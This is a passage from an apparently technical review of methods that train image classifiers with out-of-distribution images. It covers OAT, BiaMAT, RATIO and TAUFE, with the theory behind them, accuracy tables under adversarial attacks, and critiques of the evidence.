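For small weights, the gradient is roughly w · E[z²]/4, where E[z²] is the feature's average squared value on the OOD images. The uniform label therefore acts like weight decay with a separate strength for each feature. If κ = 1 and σ_2 = 1, then E[z_2²] = 2. In the time the undesirable feature loses half its weight, the desirable feature loses about 0.3% of its own if σ_1 = 0.1, 29% if σ_1 = 1, and 75% if σ_1 = 2.

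So OAT is selective only if the desirable features barely vary on the OOD images. That seems plausible for camels and bedrooms, but less so for similar classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped so much that a standard detector using them scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the training classes, where 0.5 is chance. If dogs were the OOD images, the uniform label would probably weaken features that the network needs to recognise cats.

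Wan, Jiang and colleagues make a similar objection in *AOE* (2026), using a school bus as the OOD image and "truck" as one of the target classes. They prove that training towards the uniform label shrinks the differences between class scores, including the meaningful one between "truck" and "cat". They instead use a softened version of the network's own prediction as the label, so a school bus can remain closer to "truck" than to "cat". This improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, though we can't tell from better detection whether the network relies less on undesirable features.

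The uniform label could also hurt on shifted test data. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a lower bound on the average cross-entropy loss there:

loss on shifted data ≥ C − √2 · √(OOD loss − log c) − 2D.

C is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network, and D measures how differently such networks can behave on the two kinds of image. As the OOD loss falls to its minimum of log c, the middle term disappears and the bound rises. If the network responds to a camel on a motorway much as it does to an OOD image, training it to make uncertain predictions on OOD images will also make its prediction for the camel uncertain. The bound is uninformative when D is large. An uncertain prediction can also still be correct.

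The same gradients could teach a network to ignore beige only in bedrooms. Suppose one feature responds to beige anywhere, and another responds to beige only when the picture also contains a bed. If every OOD image contains a bed, the two features always have the same value on those images and receive the same gradient. Starting from weights of 1 and 0, training on the OOD images ends at 0.5 and −0.5. The two contributions cancel in bedrooms, but a picture of a camel on sand has no bed, so only the first feature responds and half of the original reliance on beige remains. If training on the target images favors a weight of 1 on beige, weights of 1 and −1 would fit both sets of images and remove none of that reliance.

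The Gaussian model excludes this solution because each feature has independent noise. More varied OOD images should make it less likely, since the second feature would have to match beige in bedrooms, street scenes and every other kind of image. The theorems also assume a fixed feature extractor, whereas OAT trains the whole network. The argument requires desirable and undesirable features to be cleanly separated before the last layer, and Park and colleagues object that real networks do not do this.

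### The training objectives and the algorithm

Training on OOD images alone would teach the network to give the same answer to everything. OAT therefore adds their loss to the usual loss on the target images. Write x for a target image with label y, x′ for an OOD image and U for the uniform label. The objective for ordinary training, OAT-S, is to minimise

E[ L(x, y) ] + α · E[ L(x′, U) ],

and the objective for adversarial training, OAT-A, is to minimise

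E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ] + α · E[ max over δ in S of L(x′ + δ, U) ].

The positive number α sets the balance. If it is too small, the undesirable features keep their weight. If it is too large, the uniform label also suppresses features that the network needs, as Theorem 3 warns. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw n/2 target images and n/2 OOD images.
2. For OAT-A, alter both halves to raise the loss, using the true labels for the target images and the uniform label for the OOD images. For OAT-S, leave the images as they are.
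3. Calculate the average loss for each half, multiply the OOD average by α, and add the two.
4. Change all the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Lee and colleagues compared OAT with networks that received n target images per step (n = 128 in most experiments), so the OAT networks saw half as many target images in the same number of steps. This makes any gain from OAT more impressive, although adversarial training on the OOD half takes as much computation as training on target images.

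They set α to 1 in most experiments. For ordinary training on about 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, they lowered it to 0.2 for small pictures and 0.1 for larger ones. With only 100 training images, they kept it at 1. The lower values suggest that strong regularisation is less useful when there are enough target images, which fits their view that undesirable features are a bigger problem when data are scarce.

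The choice of α also affects which attacks the network resists. When Lee and colleagues raised α from 1 to 5 in adversarial training, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 57.45% to 59.48%, but robust accuracy against CW, an attack that maximises a different loss, fell from 52.65% to 51.24%. They think this is because OOD images contain relatively few of the features that CW exploits.

### The uniform label in outlier detection

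Researchers had already used the uniform label in outlier detection, where the aim is to recognize that an image belongs to none of the target classes. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, a different group, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), added a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform label and the network's output on OOD images. This divergence equals the cross-entropy minus log c, a constant that does not affect the gradients, so their objective is the same as OAT-S with a different name for α. They also trained a second network to generate outliers close to the target data.

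Accuracy on the target classes rose slightly, despite a warning that the penalty might lower it. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 80.14% to 80.56%. With the datasets swapped, accuracy on house numbers rose from 93.82% to 94.23%.

Their detection results are more worrying for OAT. They set the detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how many OOD images it caught. Training with house numbers as the outliers raised the share of house numbers caught from 13.7% to 99.8%. But for LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms, the share fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. The network had learned to be less confident about house numbers, but not about bedrooms. In the swapped experiment, with CIFAR-10 pictures as the outliers, the detector caught at least 99.9% of every OOD set. Varied outliers may carry over better, or house numbers may just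 be easier to tell apart from other pictures. These tests measured confidence, not reliance on undesirable features, but they give us reason not to assume that suppression learned from house numbers carries over to pictures of camels.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large, varied collections of real images as outliers. Their classifier objective has the same form as OAT-S, with a weight of 0.5 for images, and they usually fine-tuned a trained network with it for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They chose the weight so that it would barely affect classification accuracy, whereas OAT uses the same loss to increase accuracy. They also tried noisy, distorted images as outliers, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

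The closest predecessor of OAT-A is RATIO, from *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020). RATIO also trains on altered target images with their true labels and altered OOD images with the uniform label. The main difference is that RATIO limits the total size of an alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. It was meant to make a network's confidence more reliable and its decisions easier to explain.

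Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods are practically identical but say, a little unfairly, that the earlier work did not address generalisation. In that work, Augustin and colleagues reported that adding the OOD images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 73.3%. They suggested that the training stops spurious features from changing the network's confidence, and that this carries over to the target images. OAT's contribution was to work out this explanation in a mathematical model and extend it to ordinary training.

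Augustin and colleagues also tested an older method, ACET, which trains on altered OOD images but leaves the target images unaltered. This makes it a much more direct test of whether suppression carries over. The table gives robust accuracy on the target data:

| Target data | OOD images | Ordinary training | Altered OOD images only (ACET) | Altered target images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Varied web images | 0.0% | 52.3% | 70.4% |
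| House numbers | Varied web images | 0.9% | 28.8% | 68.1% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 0.0% | 6.2% | 47.7% |

The ACET networks had never trained on an altered target image, so their resistance to attack must have come from the altered OOD images. Adding unaltered OOD images with uniform labels gave almost no robust accuracy on any of the three datasets.

The web images used with CIFAR-10 came from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which also contains the CIFAR-10 pictures, so that result is less surprising. The house-number result is stronger evidence that suppression can carry over between unrelated datasets, although ACET gave well under half the protection of training on altered house numbers. The ImageNet result is much weaker, even though both sets of images came from the same source. The ImageNet pictures were larger and the attack had a different size limit,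 so the rows are not directly comparable, but the result still shows that little of the suppression may carry over even when the images share a source.

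## Which unrelated datasets improve accuracy, and by how much?

The ACET networks' only protection was what carried over from the OOD images. Networks trained with OAT also learn directly from the target images, so they have less to gain from the OOD images. Lee and colleagues measured the gain on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and on ten classes of ImageNet. The largest gains came against weaker attacks or with very few training images. Against the strongest attack, or with a full training set, most gains were under two percentage points, and images of house numbers sometimes added nothing.

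### Gains against attacks

For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Lee and colleagues took OOD images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, so they needed to filter out animals and vehicles. They trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for everything else, using a million random pictures with unrelated search keywords as examples of "everything else". They ran it over the whole collection and kept the million pictures it most confidently classified as "everything else".

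They tried OAT with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. For comparison, they tested CutMix, which pastes patches from some training pictures into others and needs no extra images. The strongest test was AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

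| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.48% | 49.92% | 50.80% | 48.29% |
| Adversarial training with CutMix | 89.35% | 53.39% | 52.35% | 49.05% |
| Adversarial training with OAT | 86.63% | 56.77% | 52.38% | 49.98% |
| TRADES | 85.24% | 55.69% | 54.04% | 52.83% |
| TRADES with OAT | 86.76% | 59.66% | 55.71% | 54.63% |

OAT raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training by 6.9 points under PGD but only 1.7 under AutoAttack. The PGD score was 1.6 points higher than the AutoAttack score without OAT and 6.8 points higher with it, so PGD missed many more of the OAT network's weaknesses. This may be because PGD searches for alterations that raise the cross-entropy loss, which it can do by making a right answer less confident without making it wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that the AutoAttack result shows OAT does more than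 hide the gradients that attacks follow. Their argument supports the 1.7-point gain, but not the other five or so points measured under PGD.

The same problem affects the choice of α, the weight on the OOD loss. A larger α raises accuracy against PGD but lowers it against CW, so choosing α by PGD accuracy would select the network with the lowest accuracy against CW.

OAT's lead over CutMix was also small, at 0.9 points under AutoAttack and almost zero under CW. The CutMix network was 2.7 points more accurate on unaltered images.

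On CIFAR-100, OAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 22.76% to 25.36% with standard adversarial training, and from 26.91% to 27.83% with TRADES. The largest gain was on the ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with pictures from the other 990 classes as OOD data. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.34% to 53.83%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The extra images may have helped more here because the target set had only 9,894 training images, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

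Lee and colleagues do not say how much these robust accuracies vary between training runs. As a rough guide, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a fast method of adversarial training, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. If OAT varies by a similar amount, a gain of 1.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gain of 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from it.

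That 50.45% came from a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the WideResNet-34-10 that Lee and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The larger design does not always score higher. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists only 49.10% for one version with an added defence. The top network on the public leaderboard RobustBench scores 73.71% and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Another network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack brings it down to 73.10%.

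*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average accuracy under attack of 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard tested against attacks of the same size. TRADES with OAT, at 54.63%, would be slightly above that average. The 98 networks had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, about 7.6 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design. Extra images have therefore not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness, though the loss has shrunk for the best networks.

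### House numbers, cartoons, clothes and scenes

To test how widely datasets share non-robust features, Lee and colleagues repeated the adversarial training with OOD images that have little to do with the target classes. They used house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), characters from *The Simpsons*, pictures of fashion products, scenes from Places365, and objects without backgrounds from VisDA-17.

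| Target data | OOD images | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.48% | 50.41% | 51.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86.16% | 53.70% | 52.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cartoon characters | 86.79% | 53.88% | 52.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion products | 85.84% | 53.27% | 51.70% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | None | 82.80% | 49.00% | 48.91% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Scenes | 82.37% | 59.86% | 56.23% |
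| Ten ImageNet classes | VisDA-17 objects | 82.46% | 55.34% | 53.80% |

Every OOD set improved accuracy under both attacks but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Fashion products and VisDA-17 helped less than the other sets, so Lee and colleagues suggest that non-robust features come from the complexity of natural images. But they did not report AutoAttack results for these sets. On CIFAR-10, the gains under CW were only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and in the main experiment an even larger CW gain came with a modest gain under AutoAttack. The claim that house numbers share non-robust features with animals and vehicles therefore needed a stronger test.

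### Gains in ordinary training

Lee and colleagues expected undesirable features to do more harm when training images are scarce, because the network has less evidence about which features are reliable. They therefore ran the experiments without attacks on both small and full training sets. These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Target data | OOD images | Small training set | Full training set |
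|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 65.44% | 94.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 68.56% | 94.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cartoon characters | 70.08% | 94.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | 72.49% | 95.20% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | None | 37.90% | 86.93% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | VisDA-17 objects | 36.21% | 86.71% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Scenes | 41.84% | 88.37% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Other ImageNet classes | 42.18% | 87.88% |

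The small training sets had 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the ImageNet classes, whose images were again 64 pixels wide. Adding the tiny images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7 points with the small training set and by 0.7 points with all 50,000 images. The smaller gain still removed about one error in eight. House numbers and cartoons helped considerably with the small CIFAR-10 set but had no effect with the full one.

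On CIFAR-100, adding unrelated pictures raised accuracy even when the full training set was used, from 74.87% to 75.65% with house numbers, 76.03% with cartoons and 76.30% with tiny images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so this also fits the idea that unrelated pictures help more when training data is scarce.

On both CIFAR datasets, cartoons helped at least as much as house numbers, except on the full CIFAR-10 set, where house numbers were ahead by a negligible amount. This is hard to explain by shared camera traces, since house numbers are photographs and cartoons are not. The cartoons may have more varied shapes and colours, or they may be harder for the network to distinguish from the CIFAR images.

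VisDA-17 is the clearest case of an OOD dataset that did not help. At 64 pixels, it lowered accuracy from 37.90% to 36.21% with 100 training images and made almost no difference with the full training set. But at 160 pixels, it raised accuracy from 33.36% to 35.93% with 100 images. The two experiments used different networks, so resolution may not explain the reversal. With so few training images, changes of about two points could also be partly due to chance.

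Lee and colleagues also tested extra images of the target classes, using CIFAR-10-like pictures labelled automatically by a trained classifier. On the full CIFAR-10 set, these raised accuracy to 95.28%, barely more than the 95.20% from OAT, and combining them with the unrelated images gave 95.53%. On CIFAR-100, the automatically labelled pictures were clearly better than OAT, with 77.24% against 76.30%.

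### A task where OAT can remove too much

If OAT works by suppressing features that the task does not need, it should help less when the network has few useful features. Lee and colleagues tested this on ten dog breeds from ImageNet, which are much harder to tell apart than the ten classes they used originally. The OOD images came from the other ImageNet classes.

| Training images | 64 pixels, no OOD | 64 pixels, OAT | 160 pixels, no OOD | 160 pixels, OAT |
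|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.42% | 22.74% | 20.03% | 23.64% |
| 250 | 25.48% | 30.07% | 25.36% | 30.05% |
| 1,250 | 47.04% | 48.84% | 50.69% | 60.01% |
| 2,500 | 57.12% | 58.14% | 64.82% | 70.39% |
| All | 75.77% | 75.17% | 81.22% | 83.16% |

At 160 pixels, OAT improved accuracy for every training set size, by up to 9.3 points. At 64 pixels, the benefit shrank as the training set grew, and accuracy fell slightly with the full set. Lee and colleagues think that shrinking the pictures destroyed many of the details that distinguish one breed from another. In their view, OAT helps a network that fits its training images too closely, but not one that fits them poorly.

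The other ImageNet classes include more than a hundred additional dog breeds. If many of those pictures got through the filter, the uniform label would have weakened the features the network needed. This probably wasn't the main problem in ordinary training, because scenes gave a similar result at 64 pixels (75.63%). The choice of dataset mattered more in adversarial training, where clean accuracy fell from 53.64% to 48.24% with the other ImageNet classes but only to 50.45% with scenes. Scenes also gave slightly better accuracy under attack.

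### BiaMAT: deciding which images keep their labels

A photograph of an aircraft carrier could help a network learn what ships look like, but giving it a uniform label discards that information. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (Lee and Lee, 2022) proposed BiaMAT, a method that treats such pictures differently. Lee and Lee, who had both also worked on OAT, call the extra images auxiliary data because some may show target classes.

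BiaMAT uses one feature extractor with two last layers, one for the target classes and one for the auxiliary classes. For CIFAR-10, training works as follows:

1. Train adversarially on the target images alone for five epochs.
2. Find the network's average confidence on a batch of target images, meaning the average of its highest class probabilities. Multiply this by a constant, such as 0.55, to get a threshold. If the average confidence is 60%, the threshold is 33%.
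3. At each later step, draw 128 target images and 128 auxiliary images.
4. Check the network's confidence that each auxiliary image belongs to some target class. If it is below the threshold, give the image the uniform label. Otherwise, let it keep its own label, which the second last layer learns to predict.
5. Calculate the adversarial losses, multiply the auxiliary part by α, add it to the target part and update the weights.

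After training, the only last layer needed is the one for the target classes. The pictures with uniform labels are meant to suppress non-robust features, as in OAT. Those that keep their labels are also meant to teach the network useful robust features, such as the shape of a hull.

Keeping every label would risk negative transfer, where learning the auxiliary task makes the network worse at the target task. A network that learns to read house numbers may devote some of its features to the shapes of digits, which don't help it recognise a frog. Before testing the full method, Lee and Lee compared the two extremes of keeping all the auxiliary images' own labels and giving them all the uniform label. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training without auxiliary images scored 48.53%.

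| Auxiliary images | All own labels | All uniform labels | BiaMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 47.44% | 48.53% | 48.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.48% | 49.89% | 50.08% |
| Scenes | 48.88% | 49.24% | 49.48% |
| ImageNet | 50.33% | 49.81% | 50.78% |

ImageNet was the only auxiliary set that did better with its own labels than with uniform ones, probably because it contains many animals and vehicles. BiaMAT beat both approaches every time, but it led the better one by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and the smaller differences could easily be noise.

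With uniform labels, images of house numbers gave exactly the same accuracy as no auxiliary images. With BiaMAT, they added only 0.08 points to standard adversarial training and 0.01 to TRADES. House numbers did appear to help BiaMAT against PGD, raising accuracy from 50.87% to 51.90%. The earlier gains under PGD and CW are therefore weak evidence that house numbers make a network harder to fool.

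House numbers and CIFAR-10 may still share non-robust features. Training on altered CIFAR-10 pictures may already suppress the shared features, so that adding house numbers has no further effect. The network may also learn a separate rule for house numbers, since they are easy to recognise as a group. In the 2017 outlier-detection experiment, training on house numbers made a network less confident about house numbers but not about bedrooms. The house-number results under the strongest attack don't support Lee and colleagues' claim that very different datasets share non-robust features. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results support it better, but those images are much more like the target data.

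### What the confidence threshold selects

About a third of ImageNet pictures were above the threshold in Lee and Lee's CIFAR-10 experiment. The share was 85% for aeroplane classes, 68% for ships and 50% for cats, compared with 29% for classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The threshold therefore separates target-like pictures from others reasonably well, but far from perfectly.

Among the exceptions, about 75% of grey whale pictures were above the threshold, as were 73% of dock pictures and 72% of sandbar pictures. Lee and Lee point out that whales and ships usually appear against the same background, the sea. They regard this as an advantage, since the network can learn finer distinctions by telling such classes apart.

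BiaMAT's confidence threshold could also be a weakness, because it cannot distinguish a picture that shares core features with the target data from one that shares only a background. If the network confuses a whale with a ship because both are surrounded by water, then water is the undesirable feature. A uniform label would directly train the network not to use water as evidence for "ship", but BiaMAT keeps the whale label. Learning to recognise whales may improve the feature extractor, but it does not directly train the target layer to stop treating water as evidence of a ship.

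The choice of label matters most for pictures that closely resemble the target classes. Lee and Lee selected the 100,000 ImageNet images closest to CIFAR-10 as auxiliary data. With these images, OAT scored 51.54% under AutoAttack and BiaMAT 57.01%. Lee and Lee say OAT made the network less robust here, which implies that the relevant baseline was TRADES, with 53.93%.

Other ways of using extra images suffered more from negative transfer. When Lee and Lee trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, its AutoAttack accuracy was 42.36%, compared with 55.30% when they used ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100. They also labelled extra images automatically with CIFAR-10 classes. With CIFAR-100 images, this gave 50.81%, below the TRADES baseline, because many of the images showed none of those classes. With the 100,000 most CIFAR-like ImageNet images, it gave 56.56%,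 almost as good as BiaMAT.

Adding more datasets did not reliably help either. Standard adversarial training with BiaMAT reached 50.78% accuracy with ImageNet but 49.58% with both ImageNet and scenes. Lee and Lee suspect that the less useful images dilute each training batch. In a separate experiment without attacks, they added noisy CIFAR-10 images to a training set of clean ones. The error rate rose from 7.32% to 7.45% with batches of 128, but fell from 10.55% to 10.23% with batches of 1,024. Larger batches may leave enough useful images in each step for the added ones to help.

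### Why a few extra images can help and many can hurt

The amount of extra data matters as well as its content. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a training set contains extra images that the developer mistakes for target data. Unlike in OAT, these images had labels from the target task. In one experiment, the task was to tell birds from cats, and the extra images were birds and cats rotated by a fixed angle. In another, they were ships and trucks, labelled as if they belonged to the same two classes.

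They explain the effect with a classifier that uses a single number. Suppose the two target classes have averages of −5 and +5, and a standard deviation of 10. The classifier estimates the two averages from its training samples and places its threshold halfway between them, so the ideal threshold is 0. In the extra data, both averages are higher by Δ = 1.6. With n target samples and m extra samples, the threshold's mean squared error is

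(mΔ/(n + m))² + 100/(n + m).

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as the extra samples pull the threshold towards 1.6. The second is the variance, or random error, which shrinks as the total number of samples grows. With 100 target samples, the formula gives:

| Extra samples | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
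| 100 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 1.64 | 0.20 | 1.84 |

25 extra samples improve the classifier, but 100 make it worse, even though they all come from the same source. If there were many more target samples, the variance would already be small and the extra samples would help little.

De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. Adding slightly rotated pictures of birds and cats to the training data steadily reduced the error. When the pictures were rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, adding a few reduced the error, but adding many increased it. Standard remedies, such as pre-training or randomly cropping and flipping the pictures, did not prevent this increase. But when the target was CIFAR-10, adding ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes kept improving accuracy, because the two datasets were similar enough.

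When the developer knows which images are extra, giving them less weight in the loss solves most of the problem. In De Silva and colleagues' experiments, giving the target images very close to 100% of the weight, but never all of it, worked best, so even very different images had some value.

We should be careful about applying this to OAT, because a uniform label does not push an image towards a particular wrong class. OAT also fixes the proportion of OOD images in each batch, so a larger OOD collection adds variety without giving OOD images more weight in training. But choosing α involves a similar balance. Lee and colleagues lowered it for the larger ImageNet training sets, as we would expect if extra images are most valuable when target images are scarce.

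### What else could explain the gains?

OAT might work mainly as a general regulariser, something that discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with random CIFAR-10 labels. An ordinary network again memorised the labels, but a network trained with OAT continued to make many errors. They interpret this as evidence that OAT restricts the network to features strongly correlated with the labels, but we would expect the same result from any strong regulariser.

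A comparison of OAT with Mixup makes this explanation more plausible. Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, and uses no unrelated images. On the full CIFAR-10 set, the error rate was 5.54% with ordinary training, 4.80% with OAT, 4.11% with Mixup and 3.88% with both. Mixup alone also beat OAT alone on the ten ImageNet classes at both resolutions. Much of OAT's benefit in ordinary training can therefore be achieved without unrelated images, though the further gain from combining the methods suggests that their effects differ somewhat.

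With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, adding tiny images raised accuracy by more than twice as much as adding house numbers, even though all the OOD sets received the same uniform label. General regularisation does not easily explain this difference. The difference fits the theory that tiny images share more undesirable features with CIFAR-10, but tiny images are also more varied, which could make them better regularisers even if they shared no more features with it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the network quickly memorised noise images, which suggests that variety matters.

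A better test would measure the overlap in features before training and check whether that overlap predicts the gain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how well OAT will work for a particular pair of datasets, and they leave measuring shared features to future work. Another useful test would compare OAT with a network trained on softened labels for its target images, since softened labels would discourage overconfidence without OOD images.

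Target-like pictures are a less likely explanation for OAT's gain with tiny images. The filter removed most of them, and any that remained would have received uniform labels, which should make the network worse at recognising those classes. BiaMAT's comparison supports this, since OAT did badly with CIFAR-like pictures. Target-like pictures probably do explain much of BiaMAT's own gain with ImageNet.

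OAT may also have benefited from seeing fewer target images per step. With 2,500 training images, the ordinary network went through the training set about 205 times, and the OAT network about 102 times. Fewer repetitions can reduce overfitting. However, Lee and colleagues recorded each network's best test accuracy at any point during ordinary training, so training for too long could not have lowered the ordinary network's recorded accuracy.

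Recording results this way makes scores too high, because choosing the best moment by looking at the test set rewards lucky fluctuations. Lee and colleagues did the same in adversarial training, where they recorded the highest robust accuracy on the test set after the first reduction in the learning rate. The practice inflates both networks' scores, so much of the bias should cancel out when we compare them, but it will favour whichever network fluctuates more. This could matter for the 0.7-point gain on full CIFAR-10, which is 74 of the 10,000 test pictures. It could hardly account for the 7-point gain with 2,500 training images or the 5.5-point gain under AutoAttack on the ImageNet classes.

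None of the OAT experiments used shifted test data. The test pictures came from the same collections as the target training pictures, with or without adversarial alterations, so a background that predicted the class in training usually predicted it in testing too. A network could therefore improve on all of these tests and still rely on backgrounds, for example by mistaking a camel on a road for a cow.

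## Does suppressing the features inside the network work better?

OAT constrains a network's output for a bedroom image, but not the activations that produce it. TAUFE, the method of Park and colleagues, acts on the activations of the penultimate layer. If these are all zero for a bedroom image, nothing in the image can influence the prediction.

### The objective

Write f(x′) for the penultimate activations of an OOD image x′. TAUFE minimises

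E[ L(x, y) ] + λ · E[ ‖f(x′)‖² ],

where ‖f(x′)‖² is the sum of the squared activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Park and colleagues searched for the best λ and settled on 0.1 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.01 for ten ImageNet classes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of target images and a batch of OOD images.
2. Update the feature extractor to lower the whole objective.
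3. Update the last layer to lower only the loss on the target images.

The separate updates give the same result as a single joint update would, because the penalty does not involve the last layer's weights and so its gradient for them is zero. Leaving the last layer out of the penalty also lets TAUFE work with any kind of last layer. For example, it can train a network that outputs the corners of a box around a bird. OAT can't be used on such a network because it works by making class probabilities uniform.

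### The objection to the uniform label

Park and colleagues also argue that TAUFE is better than OAT at classification. Their argument has five steps:

1. The uniform label pushes the scores of all classes to be equal on an OOD image. Ignoring constants, the score for class k is z·w_k, where z is the list of activations and w_k the list of last-layer weights for that class.
2. The squared distance between the two lists is ‖z‖² + ‖w_k‖² − 2z·w_k. If all the w_k have the same length, equal scores put z at the same distance from every class, which is on the decision boundary.
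3. A target image's activations are the sum of a desirable part and an undesirable part, while an OOD image has only the undesirable part.
4. The datasets share undesirable features, so OAT also moves the undesirable part of a target image to the boundary.
5. The image's total activations therefore move towards the boundary, and different classes become more alike. Park and colleagues call this feature entanglement.

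The supplement to Park and colleagues writes this out for two classes with desirable parts d₊ and d₋. After OAT, an image of the first class has the activations

d₊ + α(d₊ + d₋)/2 + r,

where r is at right angles to both desirable parts. After TAUFE, only d₊ remains.

Suppose a network has two activations, a camel score and a cow score. A camel contributes (1, 0) and a cow (0, 1). With ordinary training, a beige surface adds 0.6 to the camel score. OAT spreads this evenly over both scores, which corresponds to α = 0.6 and r = 0.

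| Training | Beige bedroom | Camel on beige | Cow on beige | Cosine between the two animals | Cow's lead in the last picture but one column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|

| Ordinary | (0.6, 0) | (1.6, 0) | (0.6, 1) | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| OAT | (0.3, 0.3) | (1.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 1.3) | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| TAUFE | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 |

The last column is the cow score minus the camel score for the cow on beige. The cosine is 1 for activations that point in the same direction and 0 for activations at right angles.

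As Park and colleagues predict, the two animals remain more alike after OAT than after TAUFE, with a smaller angle between the classes. But with either method, the cow's score is 1.0 higher than the other animal's, and the classes' distance from the decision boundary is the same. A vector on the boundary adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot change the difference between them. This kind of entanglement is therefore harmless in itself when the last layer is linear.

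Step 2 also allows more solutions than the argument suggests. A ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate activations, and making ten class scores equal imposes only nine conditions on them. The undesirable part could therefore end up in r, or disappear. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) proved that all-zero activations minimise the uniform-label loss if the last layer adds no constants. OAT therefore already allows the all-zero activations that TAUFE targets.

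Networks trained with the uniform label seem to move towards suppressing the features internally. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with letters as the OOD images. The uniform label reduced the average activation length from 32.3 to 1.5 for other unfamiliar images, and from 94.9 to 50.1 for digits. In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a CIFAR-10 network trained with CIFAR-100 pictures as OOD images. The detection score for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from unfamiliar scenes by activation length alone rose from 66.5 to 97.4, where 50 is chance.

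### What the cosine similarities show

Park and colleagues measured the average cosine between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, using LSUN scenes as OOD data. It was 0.116 (an angle of about 83 degrees) with ordinary training, 0.286 (about 73 degrees) with OAT and 0.095 (about 85 degrees) with TAUFE. OAT therefore brought the classes closer together, while TAUFE had little effect.

However, OAT also raised accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 set from 94.22% to 94.61%. If a higher cosine between classes were harmful, OAT should have lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training. A component common to every image would raise all the cosines without affecting the predictions, so the measurement supports the argument's description of the geometry but not its claim that this geometry degrades classification.

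### Can the network satisfy the penalty by shrinking everything?

TAUFE's objective does not prevent a network from dividing all its activations by ten and multiplying the last layer's weights by ten. This would reduce the penalty to a hundredth of its previous value without changing the network's scores.

Weight decay penalises large weights, so it somewhat limits how far the network can shrink its activations and enlarge its last-layer weights to compensate. Park and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, which adds 0.00025 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. If the sum for the last layer equals the average squared length of the OOD activations and λ = 0.1, the two penalties balance when the activations are about 4.5 times smaller and the last-layer weights 4.5 times larger. This rescaling removes 95% of the activation penalty without making the network ignore any features.

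Rescaling alone changes no predictions, so it cannot explain TAUFE's gains in accuracy. But it can lower the penalty, so a low penalty is poor evidence of suppression. Park and colleagues also show a plot in which OOD images gather between two classes, but they made it with t-SNE, which does not preserve lengths or angles.

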